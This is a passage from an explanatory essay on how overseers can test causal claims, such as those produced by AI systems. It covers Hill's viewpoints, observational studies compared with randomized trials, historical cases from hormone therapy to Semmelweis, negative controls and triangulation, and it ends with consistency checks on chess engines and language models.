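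Two of the strongest influences, confounding and statistical significance, were ones Hill discussed outside his list. The odds that an epidemiologist would accept a cause were 8.1 times as high when there were no known confounders as when there were unadjusted confounders. They were 4.5 times as high when the result was statistically significant, and 7.2 times as high when the p-value was below 0.001. (The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real association.) The strength of the association mattered less. A risk ratio between 1.5 and 2 doubled the odds compared with a ratio of 1.5 or lower, and a ratio above 2 multiplied them by 3.6.

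Some of the epidemiologists' reasoning in the experiment was also poor. They tended to discount results whose p-values were just above the conventional threshold of 0.05, although a p-value of 0.051 is practically the same evidence as one of 0.049. Holman and colleagues also found flawed logic in the epidemiologists' judgments about specificity. Because the chemical and the disease were invented, none of the answers could be true or false. The odds ratios therefore describe what persuades epidemiologists, and Swaen and van Amelsvoort may have partly measured the same thing.

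### Known drug side effects

Research on drug side effects comes closer to a real test because researchers have reference lists of drug and illness pairs, which include both established side effects and pairs believed to be unrelated. In two studies, one research group turned five of Hill's viewpoints (strength, temporality, specificity, dose-response and experiment) into features that a computer could calculate from British patients' records.

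The first, *Attributes for Causal Inference in Longitudinal Observational Databases* (Reps, Garibaldi and colleagues, 2014), calculated how closely each feature correlated with whether the drug really caused the illness. Timing did best. One timing test, which had a correlation of 0.32, checked whether doctors prescribed the drug more often after the illness than before it, a pattern that suggests the illness led to the prescription. The best measure of strength reached 0.23. Two measures of specificity had correlations below 0.07 but still added some information that the others did not. Three of the four dose-response features had no correlation. The features for experiment reached only 0.07 and overlapped too much with the timing test to add anything.

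For the experiment criterion, the researchers looked for patients who took the drug on two occasions at least a year apart and fell ill both times. They point out that the better known a side effect is, the fewer such patients there will be, because a doctor who recognises the reaction won't prescribe the drug to that patient again. For the dose-response features, the researchers could compare only doses recorded in milligrams, and some drugs were always prescribed in the same amount. The zeros may therefore have more to do with the records than with dose-response.

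The second study reached a different result on experiment. In *A Supervised Adverse Drug Reaction Signalling Framework Imitating Bradford Hill's Causality Considerations*, Reps, Garibaldi and colleagues (2016) trained a classifier on 4,249 pairs of a drug and a diagnosis code, 405 of them known side effects. They trained it on eight of nine drug groups at a time and tested it on the ninth. A classifier that used only strength ranked a real side effect above a spurious pair 74% of the time, compared with 83% for one with features for all five viewpoints.

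This time the most useful single feature was experiment, followed by the three measures of strength and then specificity. Temporality and dose-response ranked near the bottom. The ranking is only a rough guide, because importance can be split among the three similar measures of strength, making each look less useful than it would alone. The first study scored features by simple correlations, whereas the second used a random forest, which can exploit combinations of features. Experiment could matter in combination with other features even if it adds little by itself, but two studies aren't enough to show that this is why the results differ.

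In the 2016 study, the researchers also tested the classifier with ten more features, based mainly on how the database codes diagnoses and how many other drugs patients were taking. When they set it to pass 5% of the spurious pairs, it passed 58% of the real side effects on average. That is a likelihood ratio of about 12, enough to raise a 10% prior to about 56%, compared with 20% for the hypothetical check in the regulator's example.

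The figure may not apply to the kidney claim, because the classifier looked for reactions within 30 days of a prescription and kidney disease can take years to develop. Many of the 4,249 pairs were different codes for the same illness, so there were fewer than 4,249 separate tests. Neither study tested mechanism, coherence, replication or analogy, so there is no comparable measurement for those four viewpoints.

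### Comparisons with randomized trials

A randomized trial is closer to direct verification than a panel's verdict or a reference list. Some observational findings, most famously those about hormone therapy, have failed badly in trials, but well-known cases can't show how often such findings fail.

Janiaud, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Validity of observational evidence on putative risk and protective factors*, looked at the question on a large scale. They collected 3,744 associations from 57 umbrella reviews, which gather the meta-analyses on a topic. A meta-analysis pools several studies of the same association, in this case a median of seven. Janiaud and colleagues applied seven criteria that earlier umbrella reviews had used. To count as "convincing", an association needed:

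- a p-value below one in a million
- more than 1,000 cases, or more than 20,000 participants where the outcome was a measurement such as weight
- a significant result in the largest study
- a 95% prediction interval (the range in which the effect in a new study would probably fall) that excluded no effect
- no large disagreement between studies
- no sign that small studies reported different effects from large ones
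- no suspicious excess of significant results

These aren't Hill's viewpoints, though several are careful versions of replication. None of them concerns the size of the effect.

Of the 3,744 associations, 61% were statistically significant, but only 99 (2.6%) met all seven criteria. Agreement between studies was the hardest criterion to meet. Among the significant associations with complete data, 6.8% were convincing, and dropping the agreement criterion would have raised this to 10.9%.

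The criteria mostly had little overlap. This is encouraging, but Janiaud and colleagues could measure overlap only across all significant associations, without knowing which were false. Checks that often give different results for true claims may still all pass the same false ones. An association produced by a widespread hidden confounder, such as the gene Fisher proposed as a cause of both smoking and lung cancer, could meet all seven criteria.

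For 62 of the associations, the reviews also included meta-analyses of randomized trials. The trials and the observational studies pointed in opposite directions for 23 of these (37.1%). We would expect about half to disagree in direction if neither design detected anything real. For 27 (43.5%), the two results differed by more than chance would readily explain. The test used a lenient threshold, so about six of the 62 would have differed by that much even if the designs always measured the same effect.

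From the reported counts we can also see how well a significant observational result predicted a significant result in trials:

| | Significant in trials | Not significant in trials |
|---|---|---|
| Significant in observational studies | 5 | 31 |
| Not significant in observational studies | 8 | 18 |

Of the 36 associations that were significant in observational studies, only 5 (14%) were also significant in trials, and one of those went in the opposite direction. Statins were associated with more pancreatitis in observational studies and less in trials. Of the 26 associations that were not significant in observational studies, 8 (31%) were significant in trials. The sample is far too small to conclude that a significant observational result makes a significant trial result less likely, and a trial can miss a real effect because it is too small or too short. Still, statistical significance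 strongly influenced Holman's epidemiologists, and these results give no sign that it should have.

Janiaud and colleagues made a similar comparison with Mendelian randomization, which uses genes that affect an exposure as a substitute for random assignment, since people inherit them more or less by chance. In 94 comparisons, the two methods estimated effects in opposite directions 31% of the time and differed beyond chance 55% of the time. Some of the apparent conflicts were mild. In observational studies, smokers had 1.68 times the odds of depression. None of the genetic studies found a significant effect, but all except one estimated an effect in the same direction. Genetic studies can also mislead when the genes have only a weak effect on the exposure.

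Seven associations had consistent, significant support from observational studies and either trials or genetic studies. None of them had been graded "convincing" under the seven criteria, and three had been graded only "weak". Few associations with the top grade were ever tested in trials, so these results don't show that the grade is useless. For example, the reviews of statins and vitamin D compared observational results with trials, but none of the 163 associations they covered was graded convincing.

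### Why other comparisons look better

Other researchers have found much closer agreement. In a review for Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, Anglemyer, Horvath and Bero (2014) pooled 14 earlier comparisons and found that odds ratios from trials and observational studies differed by 8% on average, which chance could explain. In an updated Cochrane review, Toews and colleagues (2024) again found an average difference of 8%. Bröckelmann and colleagues (2022) compared trials with cohort studies, which follow people forward in time, and found an average difference of 4%.

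Much of the contrast with Janiaud's figures comes from averaging. Suppose observational studies report twice the true effect of one drug and half that of another. The errors cancel out in the average, but a regulator who relied on either study would be badly misled. Bröckelmann and colleagues found considerable variation around their average. Janiaud and colleagues accept that the two designs may agree on average but add that single comparisons can still deviate substantially, and this spread is more useful than the average to an overseer judging one claim.

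The comparisons also cover different kinds of claim. Most of the earlier ones concerned treatments, whereas Janiaud's associations were mostly about risk factors such as body weight, diet or substances in the blood. People with low vitamin D may be ill more often because illness keeps them indoors, while a trial of vitamin D pills tests the effect of taking them. In such cases both results can be correct. Hill anticipated this in a passage quoted by Shimonovich and colleagues, saying that different results from a different inquiry cannot refute the original evidence.

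The RCT-DUPLICATE project shows how much it matters whether an observational study and a trial address the same question. Its researchers used American insurance records to imitate particular drug trials, choosing patients, comparison drugs and outcomes to resemble each trial as closely as the data allowed. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang, Schneeweiss and colleagues, 2023) reports the results for 32 trials. The correlation between the imitations' results and the trials' results was 0.82 overall, 0.93 for the 16 trials that the records allowed the researchers to imitate closely, and 0.53 for the other 16. The researchers made this split after seeing the data, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but we would expect such a gap if much of the disagreement between other observational studies and trials comes from comparing different questions.

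This is fairly good news for the regulator, because prescription records show who took which drug and when, and the staff can compare the suspect drug with another blood-pressure drug, as a trial would. But the regulator shouldn't expect a correlation of 0.93. RCT-DUPLICATE studied drugs and outcomes that someone had already thought worth the cost of a trial, while an AI system may have searched thousands of pairs and reported the most striking. Many more of its claims could therefore be false, even if each analysis is just as well designed.

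### Ioannidis's reassessment of the nine viewpoints

John Ioannidis, the senior author of the Janiaud study, assessed each viewpoint in *Exposure-wide epidemiology* (2016), drawing on what epidemiologists have learned from large collections of studies. He argued that experiment remains important and that replication is essential. He thought temporality made sense but was often hard to document. He saw little evidence that causes in nature are specific, and thought it often unclear how to model a dose-response pattern or put coherence into practice. He argued that mechanism and analogy don't work well in most fields and that appeals to them have mostly done harm, with possible exceptions.

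Ioannidis suggested that the strength criterion may even need to be reversed, so that small effects are more believable than large ones, because most large effects shrink or vanish in later research and turn out to be errors or biases. This seems to contradict Swaen's formula, which gives strength by far the greatest weight, and Cornfield's inequality, which shows that a strong association is hard to explain by confounding.

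The conflict is smaller than it looks, because the strength of an association can be informative among well-studied claims and misleading among new ones. Cornfield's inequality concerns only confounding, whereas a large effect in a first, small study often comes from chance, poor measurement or selective publication of the most dramatic results. Researchers have usually studied an agent repeatedly before IARC puts it in one of its top two groups, and by then most of the large effects that would not hold up have disappeared. Smoking passed the strength check because its large risk ratio persisted through dozens of studies. A tripled risk that an AI system has just found in one database is the kind of result Ioannidis distrusts.

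Even for well-studied claims, nobody has established how strong an association must be to count as strong. *Review of 2,4-dichlorophenoxyacetic acid (2,4-D) biomonitoring and epidemiology*, which examines a common weedkiller, counts any risk ratio above 2 as strong, but Hill was uneasy about a ratio of that size for coronary thrombosis.

The case for replication also needs qualifying, because repeating observational studies evidently leaves a good deal of error in place. Every association in Janiaud's collection came from at least two studies, and many still disagreed with trials. Ioannidis's support for experiment has better backing. Experiment was the top feature in the second drug study and had the third-largest weight in Swaen's formula, although the first drug study found it useless.

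Ioannidis's doubts about mechanism are harder to assess. In Swaen's formula, a good mechanism nearly quadruples the odds of Group 1, but some of that increase was inevitable because IARC's panels consider mechanistic evidence when they assign the groups. That evidence includes whether an agent shows the known characteristics of carcinogens, a stricter standard than whether someone can think of a pathway. His doubts may hold for pathways that researchers suggest after seeing an association but not for those that laboratories have tested. None of these studies measured the two kinds of pathway separately.

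The philosopher Ward had already reached a conclusion almost as harsh, for different reasons, in *The role of causal criteria in causal inferences* (2009). He argued that Hill's criteria can't prove a cause by deduction or establish one by induction. At most they support an inference to the best explanation, in which we accept a cause because it accounts for the facts better than its rivals do, and he considered even that inference "at best, very weak". He would still use the criteria as a first step, to pick out associations that deserve more rigorous analysis. The second drug study suggests that they can do this reasonably well, though its classifier missed about 40% of the real side effects.

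## Where have plausible claims proved false, and true ones been dismissed?

Unlike an error rate, individual cases can explain why a false claim passed a check or why doctors rejected a true one, provided that later evidence settled the matter or came close. Hormone therapy for heart disease and drugs for irregular heartbeats both looked well founded until randomized trials produced evidence against them. Epidemiologists still argue over whether smoking contributes to suicide. Doctors were slow to accept two true claims, that their own hands spread childbed fever and that bacteria cause stomach ulcers.

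### Hormone therapy and heart disease

Hormone replacement therapy (estrogen, with or without a second hormone, a progestin) relieves the symptoms of menopause. By the 1990s many doctors believed that it also protected the heart. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* cites a 1998 meta-analysis of observational studies that put the relative risk of coronary heart disease at 0.70 for women taking estrogen alone and 0.66 for women taking both hormones. American prescriptions had risen from 13.6 million in 1982 to 31.7 million in 1992.

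The claim passed the replication check, because many studies had found less heart disease among users of the therapy. Investigators had also tested a mechanism for it. *Coronary Artery Disease in Women* notes that estrogen improved women's cholesterol levels in a trial called PEPI. Critics were so confident in the claim that they objected to the largest trial of the therapy, the Women's Health Initiative. *Getting It Right* reports that they called the trial a waste of money, or even unethical, because half the women would miss the "known benefits".

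The first large test was a trial known as HERS, in which 2,763 women with coronary disease took either both hormones or a placebo for an average of about four years (Hulley, Grady and colleagues, *Randomized Trial of Estrogen Plus Progestin for Secondary Prevention*, 1998). As expected, the women on hormones had 11% less LDL cholesterol, the harmful kind, and 10% more of the protective HDL than the placebo group. But 172 women on hormones had a heart attack or died of coronary disease, compared with 176 on the placebo, a relative hazard of 0.99 (95% confidence interval 0.80 to 1.22).

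The Women's Health Initiative tested the same combination in more than 16,000 women and in 2002 reported more heart disease among those on hormones, with a hazard ratio of 1.29 (1.02 to 1.63). The confidence interval from the observational studies had been 0.53 to 0.84. The two intervals don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

The usual explanation is healthy-user bias. Women who chose hormones were generally leaner and better educated, smoked less, exercised more and saw doctors more often. Any study that compared users with non-users would pick up these advantages, so the agreement between studies added little evidence of a real benefit. The association was also weak enough for ordinary advantages to explain. Inverted to give non-users' risk relative to users', 0.66 becomes about 1.5, which has an E-value of 2.4. Income, education and exercise together might well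 reach that. *Assessing observational studies of medical treatments* mentions one study in which adjusting for socioeconomic status brought the results close to those of the trials, and adds that not every observational study had found a benefit.

A different bias may matter as much. In HERS, the hazard ratio fell from 1.52 in the first year to 1.00 in the second, 0.87 in the third and 0.67 after that. *Point: Incident Exposures, Prevalent Exposures, and Causal Inference* explains that the observational studies began with women who were already taking hormones, most of whom were past the dangerous early period. A woman who died of a heart attack three months after starting hormones could never have joined such a study. When analysts of the Women's Health Initiative's observational data grouped women by how long they had used hormones, the results agreed with the trial's. If hormones cause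 early heart attacks in the most vulnerable women, the women left in the hormone group will be hardier than those left in the placebo group, so the low ratio in the later years of HERS doesn't prove that hormones eventually protect the heart.

Some researchers think the observational studies were right about the women they studied. Participants in the Women's Health Initiative were 63 on average and often more than ten years past menopause, while many women in the earlier studies had started hormones near its onset. *The Controversial History of Hormone Replacement Therapy* describes a proposed "window of opportunity" close to menopause in which the benefits exceed the risks. Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith (2017), in *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology*, point out that nobody raised this hypothesis about heart disease until after the trials had reported. The hypothesis may still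 be true, but the conflict between the observational studies and the trials can't count as evidence for it, because it was designed to explain that conflict.

*Effect of Hormone Replacement Therapy on Cardiovascular Outcomes* pooled 10 trials with 38,908 participants and found no overall effect on coronary events, though that doesn't rule out a benefit in younger women. *Promotional Tone in Reviews of Menopausal Hormone Therapy* quotes one reviewer who complained that the Women's Health Initiative had studied the wrong population, and another who wrote that using hormones to prevent chronic disease "in any population cannot be supported".

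### Drugs that steadied the heartbeat

Heart attack survivors are more likely to die suddenly if they have frequent extra beats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. Because drugs such as encainide and flecainide suppress these beats, they seemed likely to save lives. Doctors often prescribed them for this purpose, as Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) note in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*. The claim fitted what cardiologists knew and had an obvious mechanism, but nobody had shown that patients on the drugs lived longer.

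The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, tested this. Its investigators first gave each patient a drug and used a portable heart monitor to check whether it suppressed the extra beats. It did in 1,727 of 2,309 patients, and only those 1,727 were randomized. So the investigators had confirmed the first step of the mechanism in every randomized patient before the comparison began.

The *Preliminary report* (1989) shows that over the next ten months, 56 of 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide died (7.7%), compared with 22 of 725 taking a placebo (3.0%). NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. Arrhythmia, which the drugs were meant to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. The investigators stopped this part of the trial in April 1989. They continued with a third drug, moricizine,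 but according to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, a trial registry entry, they stopped that part early too because of excess deaths.

The mechanism was real but incomplete. The extra beats may have been only a sign of a damaged heart, which would explain why suppressing them did no good but not why more patients died. The drugs must therefore also have harmed patients in some other way, and the final report left the cause unknown. Evidence for one step between a treatment and an outcome shows only that the step occurs, and the treatment may also affect the outcome by other routes. The same problem arose in HERS, where the hormones improved cholesterol but did not prevent heart attacks. In the kidney example, an experiment showing that the drug irritates kidney cells would likewise give the regulator evidence for only one step.

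Doctors could hardly have discovered the problem from their own patients. Fainting, heart failure and non-fatal dangerous rhythms were about equally common in both groups, so no rise in milder harms would have warned them. At the trial's death rates, a doctor who treated 20 such patients for ten months would expect one or two deaths with the drugs and about one without them. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) concludes that doctors should no longer use treatments designed solely to suppress these beats.

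### Smoking and suicide

Smokers kill themselves more often than non-smokers, and heavy smokers more often than light ones. In one cohort, the relative risks were 1.4, 2.5 and 4.3 across three groups of increasing exposure, after adjustment for other factors. *Smoking and Neuropsychiatric Disease* reports a similar pattern among 253,033 Americans in three cohorts. Compared with people who had never smoked, the relative risk was 1.15 for former smokers, 2.69 for current smokers and 4.13 for those who smoked more than 25 cigarettes a day. *Cigarette Smoking and Suicide* (Miller, Hemenway and colleagues, 2000) found that the risk rose with the number of cigarettes among 300,000 American soldiers. *A Replication of a Possible Relationship between Elderly Suicide Rates and Smoking* lists other cohorts in Finland, Sweden and Japan with the same gradient.

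The claim that smoking causes suicide does well on replication and dose-response, and it has a possible mechanism in nicotine's effects on the brain. But George Davey Smith and colleagues called the association an artefact. The simplest rival explanation is that depression or hardship leads people both to smoke heavily and to kill themselves.

The invented numbers below show how a confounder can produce such a gradient. Each row describes 100,000 people followed for several years. Smoking has no effect here, because 1.1% of depressed people and 0.1% of everyone else die by suicide however much they smoke. But depression is more common among heavier smokers.

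| Cigarettes a day | Depressed people | Suicides among them | Suicides among the rest | All suicides | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | 55 | 95 | 150 | 1.0 |
| 1–14 | 10,000 | 110 | 90 | 200 | 1.3 |
| 15–24 | 20,000 | 220 | 80 | 300 | 2.0 |
| 25 or more | 40,000 | 440 | 60 | 500 | 3.3 |

An investigator who knew exactly who was depressed could compare depressed smokers with depressed non-smokers, and the gradient would disappear. But suppose a questionnaire detects only half of the depressed people. Among those it records as not depressed, the heaviest smokers would still have 2.8 times the non-smokers' risk, because 20,000 of those 80,000 smokers are actually depressed. The investigator could truthfully report that the association remained after adjusting for depression.

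The confounder in the table is eight times as common among the heaviest smokers as among non-smokers, and it multiplies the risk of suicide by eleven. The E-value for the observed ratio of 4.3 is about 8, so a confounder would have to be strong to fully explain the association. Mental illness is a more believable candidate than anything critics proposed for lung cancer, because it is so closely tied to suicide.

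Attempts to remove confounding have had mixed results. The association disappeared after adjustment among Swedish army recruits but persisted in the Finnish and American army cohorts. Tverdal and Thelle, in *Mortality in Relation to Smoking History*, followed about 68,000 Norwegians for 13 years and found that stress factors could explain much of the association. Accidental deaths also rose with the number of cigarettes smoked, which suggests that heavy smokers differed in ways that raised their risk of violent death generally.

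On the other side, *Suicide and Other-Cause Mortality after Early Exposure to Smoking* reports that the association remained in adolescents after the investigators used outside data to correct for depression. They also found a gradient with second-hand smoke, which could reflect a chemical effect or other kinds of trouble that are more common in households with heavy smokers.

Even the low risk among former smokers is hard to interpret. It might show that quitting helps, which would satisfy Hill's experiment viewpoint. But depressed smokers may find it harder to quit, so those who succeed may already have been at lower risk. The gradient can't settle the question, because both explanations predict it. After decades of research, Evins, Korhonen and colleagues (2017) still described the relationship as controversial in *Prospective association between tobacco smoking and death by suicide*.

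### Doctors' hands and stomach bacteria

In the 1840s, Vienna's General Hospital had two maternity clinics. Doctors and medical students, who also performed autopsies, staffed the First Clinic, and midwives staffed the Second. Admissions mostly alternated daily between the two, so the patients were probably similar. *Ignaz Philipp Semmelweis (1818–1865)* reports that 459 of 4,010 patients (11.4%) died in the First Clinic in 1846, compared with 105 of 3,754 (2.8%) in the Second.

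Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor at the First Clinic, suspected that his colleagues were carrying "cadaveric matter" from the autopsy room on their hands. A pathologist had died after being cut during an autopsy, and his body showed the same changes as the bodies of women who had died of childbed fever. In mid-1847 Semmelweis made the staff wash their hands in a chlorine solution. In 1848, mortality was 1.3% in both clinics.

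Lynøe, Juth and Eriksson (2025), in *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis*, show that most doctors first saw something much weaker than this evidence, which the medical profession is popularly said to have seen and rejected. A supporter published the results in late 1847, when mortality over seven months of handwashing had averaged 3.04%. Staff were not yet washing between patients and had spread infection from a woman with cancer of the womb to others on the ward.

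The comparison figure was also misleading. Mortality in the five months before handwashing appeared to be 5.6%, but it was probably 7.8%, because a table gave 912 births for February when the true number seems to have been 312. Monthly mortality had ranged from 0.74% to 22.55% in 1841 alone. When Semmelweis's superior, Professor Klein, attributed the improvement to natural variation, his objection was reasonable given the figures he had. The 1848 results would have been much harder to dismiss, but Semmelweis didn't publish them until 1861. *Ignaz Semmelweis* adds that friends who publicized his findings didn't mention that living patients could also be a source of infection.

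Other objections came from the medical theory of the day. Professor Levy in Copenhagen argued that the tiny amount of matter under a doctor's fingernails could not kill a patient. Many European doctors attributed disease to miasma, or bad air, which left no role for contaminated hands. Accepting the claim also meant accepting responsibility for thousands of deaths, which gave doctors a motive to reject it that was unrelated to the evidence. Even so, many doctors who rejected the theory adopted the handwashing. Lynøe and colleagues think that Semmelweis's results would have met less resistance if he had presented handwashing as a "black box" procedure, without his hypothesis.

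They contrast Semmelweis's reception with that of the surgeon Joseph Lister, who disinfected the air above the wound. Lister's method was accepted quickly, partly because it agreed with the miasma theory. It also helped that he published after Louis Pasteur had argued that microbes cause disease. The miasma theory was wrong, but it made Lister's method seem plausible and Semmelweis's implausible, even though both prevented infection.

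The history of stomach ulcers has been simplified in a similar way. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren proposed that bacteria caused ulcers, and *Helicobacter pylori-Induced Chronic Gastritis and Assessing Risks for Gastric Cancer* reports that the link met great scepticism in 1984 but was accepted within a few years. *Publish or perish* gives the familiar version, in which "Nobody believed them", so Marshall swallowed a culture of the bacteria and made himself ill.

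Historians often blame the longer, earlier delay on a 1954 study by the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer, who examined 1,180 people and found no bacteria in their stomachs, using a method unsuited to detecting the relevant kind. But Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched the English-language literature from the decade before Palmer's study and concluded that researchers had already largely abandoned the bacterial hypothesis.

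Researchers had reasonable grounds for giving up the theory that bacteria cause ulcers. Early investigators had named the wrong microbes, and others couldn't reproduce their results. One early investigator, Edward Rosenow, believed that the infection began in the teeth or tonsils, which led to the impractical advice to remove every possible source. Meanwhile, the rival theory that acid caused ulcers had produced an operation that seemed to work. Researchers who saw bacteria in ulcerated stomachs assumed that they had arrived after the damage. The general claim about bacteria was true, but it failed the replication check because its early versions were wrong in detail, and a partly correct rival fit the available evidence better.

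Hill said that none of his nine viewpoints for judging causation was indispensable, but people can still use them to veto a causal claim. *Reconceptualizing peptic ulcers as a psychosomatic disorder*, a 2026 article, requires the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* to meet all nine and denies that it causes ulcers, against the medical consensus.

### What a veto costs

Doubting surprising claims is reasonable, because most claims that contradict well-established knowledge are false. In Bayes' theorem, existing knowledge belongs in the prior odds, so a surprising claim starts with low odds that good evidence can raise. Rejecting a claim outright because it conflicts with existing knowledge amounts to setting its prior odds at zero, and no evidence can raise them because zero times any likelihood ratio is zero. Counting that knowledge in both the prior odds and a separate coherence check also penalizes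 the claim twice for the same conflict.

A coherence check can pass most true claims while rejecting most of the surprising ones. Suppose that 80 of 100 true claims agree with what experts believe and 20 contradict it, and that the check passes 76 of the 80 but only 2 of the 20. It passes 78% of the true claims overall, but rejects 18 of the 20 from which the experts had most to learn. An overseer who uses an AI system to find things that people have missed would lose much of the benefit, and might never notice, because nobody follows up the rejected claims.

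The harm also depends on what people do when a claim fails a plausibility check. If the First Clinic had matched the Second Clinic's death rate in 1846, about 350 fewer women would have died that year. Disbelief was a poor reason not to try handwashing, because even someone who gave Semmelweis's idea only a 5% chance of being right should have expected it to save about 17 lives a year, for the price of some chlorine. The same reasoning would not justify taking patients off an effective blood-pressure drug on a 5% chance that it harms the kidneys, because stopping the drug could kill people.

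### Negative controls

The head lice in the study of alcohol and tuberculosis were a negative control. Alcohol can't cause head lice, so any association between the two must come from bias. In *Negative controls and how to use them*, Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026) add that a control outcome must be open to the same biases as the outcome of interest. Investigators repeat the original analysis with the control outcome in place of the real one. They can also substitute a control exposure that can't cause the disease.

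Lawlor and colleagues used the method to test the claim that breastfeeding prevents childhood obesity. In a British cohort, breastfed children were less likely to be obese at age seven. They were also less likely, by about the same margin, to live in homes that pigeons had got into, and more likely to live in homes with mice. Breastfeeding doesn't affect whether pigeons get into a house, so the families who breastfed evidently differed from the others in where and how they lived. Those differences could also account for the lower rate of obesity. The hormone researchers could have made a similar check by comparing deaths from accidents among users and non-users.

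The main weakness of the method is that investigators can't test whether the control shares the biases of the original comparison. For example, the accident deaths in the Norwegian smoking study point to confounding only if smoking doesn't itself cause accidents and if the factors behind accidents are much the same as those behind suicide. *Negative controls* warns that an association with the control needn't mean that the main result is confounded, and that two opposing biases can cancel out and make a confounded study look unconfounded. A rare control outcome may also show no association because there are too few cases. Investigators often fail to address these problems. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers that used negative controls, of which 43.5% didn't specify the suspected bias and only 4.3% explained why the control should share it.

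Using many controls at once is more useful to the overseer. In a method devised by Schuemie and colleagues, analysts run the same analysis on dozens of exposures or outcomes that should show no effect. If the relative risks cluster around 1.3 instead of 1, a new finding of 1.5 is unremarkable, and the analysts widen its confidence interval or raise its p-value accordingly. Like the reference lists of drug side effects, these controls can also be used to estimate a check's false pass rate.

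This calibration reduces false alarms but misses more real effects. It also depends on the collection being representative of the biases in the new claim. Establishing that the pairs are unrelated takes large studies and years of experience with the drug, so controls are easiest to find for old drugs and well-studied diseases, where an overseer needs them least.

### Triangulation

Triangulation means comparing approaches whose main biases are different and, as far as anyone can tell, unrelated. Lawlor and colleagues require that the approaches address the same causal question and that investigators account for when and for how long people were exposed. Under their criteria, investigators must also state the main biases of each approach and, where possible, the direction in which each would push the result. Ideally, some of the biases push in opposite directions. If the results still agree,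 bias is a poor explanation for the agreement, because different biases would have had to produce the same answer. Running several statistical methods on the same data doesn't count as triangulation, because they all share the same unmeasured confounders and measurement errors.

Their example of blood pressure and coronary heart disease shows what the method can add to a simple count of agreeing studies:

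| Approach | Average time at lower blood pressure | Expected bias | Estimated benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized drug trials | 4.6 years | Exaggerates the benefit | Smallest |
| Cohort studies | 13.2 years | Exaggerates the benefit | Intermediate |
| Genetic studies | 54.9 years | Little | Largest |

All three approaches found that lower blood pressure meant less heart disease, but they disagreed about how much. The known biases would have made the trials and cohorts show larger benefits than the genetic studies, but they showed smaller ones. Duration explains the order better, because people whose genes give them lower blood pressure have it all their lives, whereas the trials lasted less than five years.

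In the breastfeeding example, triangulation counted against the claim. Breastfed children were slimmer in a British cohort, but not in cohorts from five poorer countries where better-off mothers were not more likely to breastfeed. A trial in Belarus gave 17,046 mothers either encouragement to breastfeed or the usual care. The encouragement changed how they fed their babies but had no effect on the children's body mass index at six or eleven. Comparisons between siblings were too small to be much use.

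Triangulation takes considerable work. Investigators need several kinds of data and expertise, and *A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* advises them to choose complementary approaches in advance instead of gathering whatever studies exist. Triangulation usually yields a judgment about whether the evidence points to a cause, without a pooled estimate or a calculated probability. When the approaches disagree, investigators may learn which study to do next, but that is little help to a regulator who has to decide soon. Investigators also have to know the biases well enough to predict their direction. For hormone therapy, they recognised the importance of timing only after the trials had contradicted the earlier studies.

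Both repairs also require studies that have measured the outcome people care about. Before CAST, cardiologists could show that the drugs suppressed extra heartbeats and that patients with extra heartbeats died more often. They could have confirmed both facts with many different methods and still not known whether the drugs killed people.

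## Do contradictions between an AI system's answers reveal its errors?

Studies that measure the outcome people care about can take years. In the meantime, an overseer can ask the AI system related questions and look for contradictions between its answers.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed this kind of test for systems that may be better than any human judge. The overseer needs a rule that the correct answers to several questions must satisfy together, but doesn't need to know the answers. For example, a team's chance of surviving the World Cup group stage can't be lower than its chance of winning the tournament. The paper tried the method on chess positions, forecasts and legal judgments.

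### Chess positions, forecasts and bail

Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any human, scores each position from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win), with 0 for a draw. Some changes to a position can't affect its true value. If the two players swap positions, the player with a given setup has the same prospects as before. If there are no pawns and nobody can castle, rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference. A position is worth the same before and after a player's only legal move. The score should also stay about the same after the program's recommended move, because it is already based on the best play.

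The table gives the share of positions in which the program's score changed by more than each amount.

| Change to the position | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting the board | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Playing the recommended move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the players' positions | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

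Large failures were rare but could be serious. In one position from a master-level game, the program estimated Black's chance of winning at 68%. After its own recommended move, the estimate fell to zero because the move let White force checkmate.

The rate for rotated and reflected boards is high partly because the researchers tried seven versions of each position and kept the largest difference. They also generated those positions at random, and pawnless positions are rare in master games. Random sampling can also understate the problem. When the researchers used a search algorithm to look for failures, they found up to nine times as many large ones.

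Fluri and colleagues asked two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, to forecast events that had not yet happened. They scored each consistency violation from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.2 as strong.

| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite must add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question must not change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| A record or running total can move in only one direction over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
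| Conditional probabilities must obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 was much more consistent except on Bayes' rule, which requires P(A given B) × P(B) to equal P(B given A) × P(A). The Bayes' rule row looks worse than it should next to the others because the researchers took the square root of the difference between the two products, so a difference of just 0.04 counted as a strong violation.

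In the legal tests, one model judged whether cases involved a violation of the European Convention on Human Rights. Rewording a randomly chosen fact rarely changed its verdict, but rewording the fact it weighted most flipped half of its "no violation" verdicts. The researchers also asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then asked again with better or worse criminal records. In 78 cases (5%), it denied bail to a suspect but granted it to the same suspect with a worse record.

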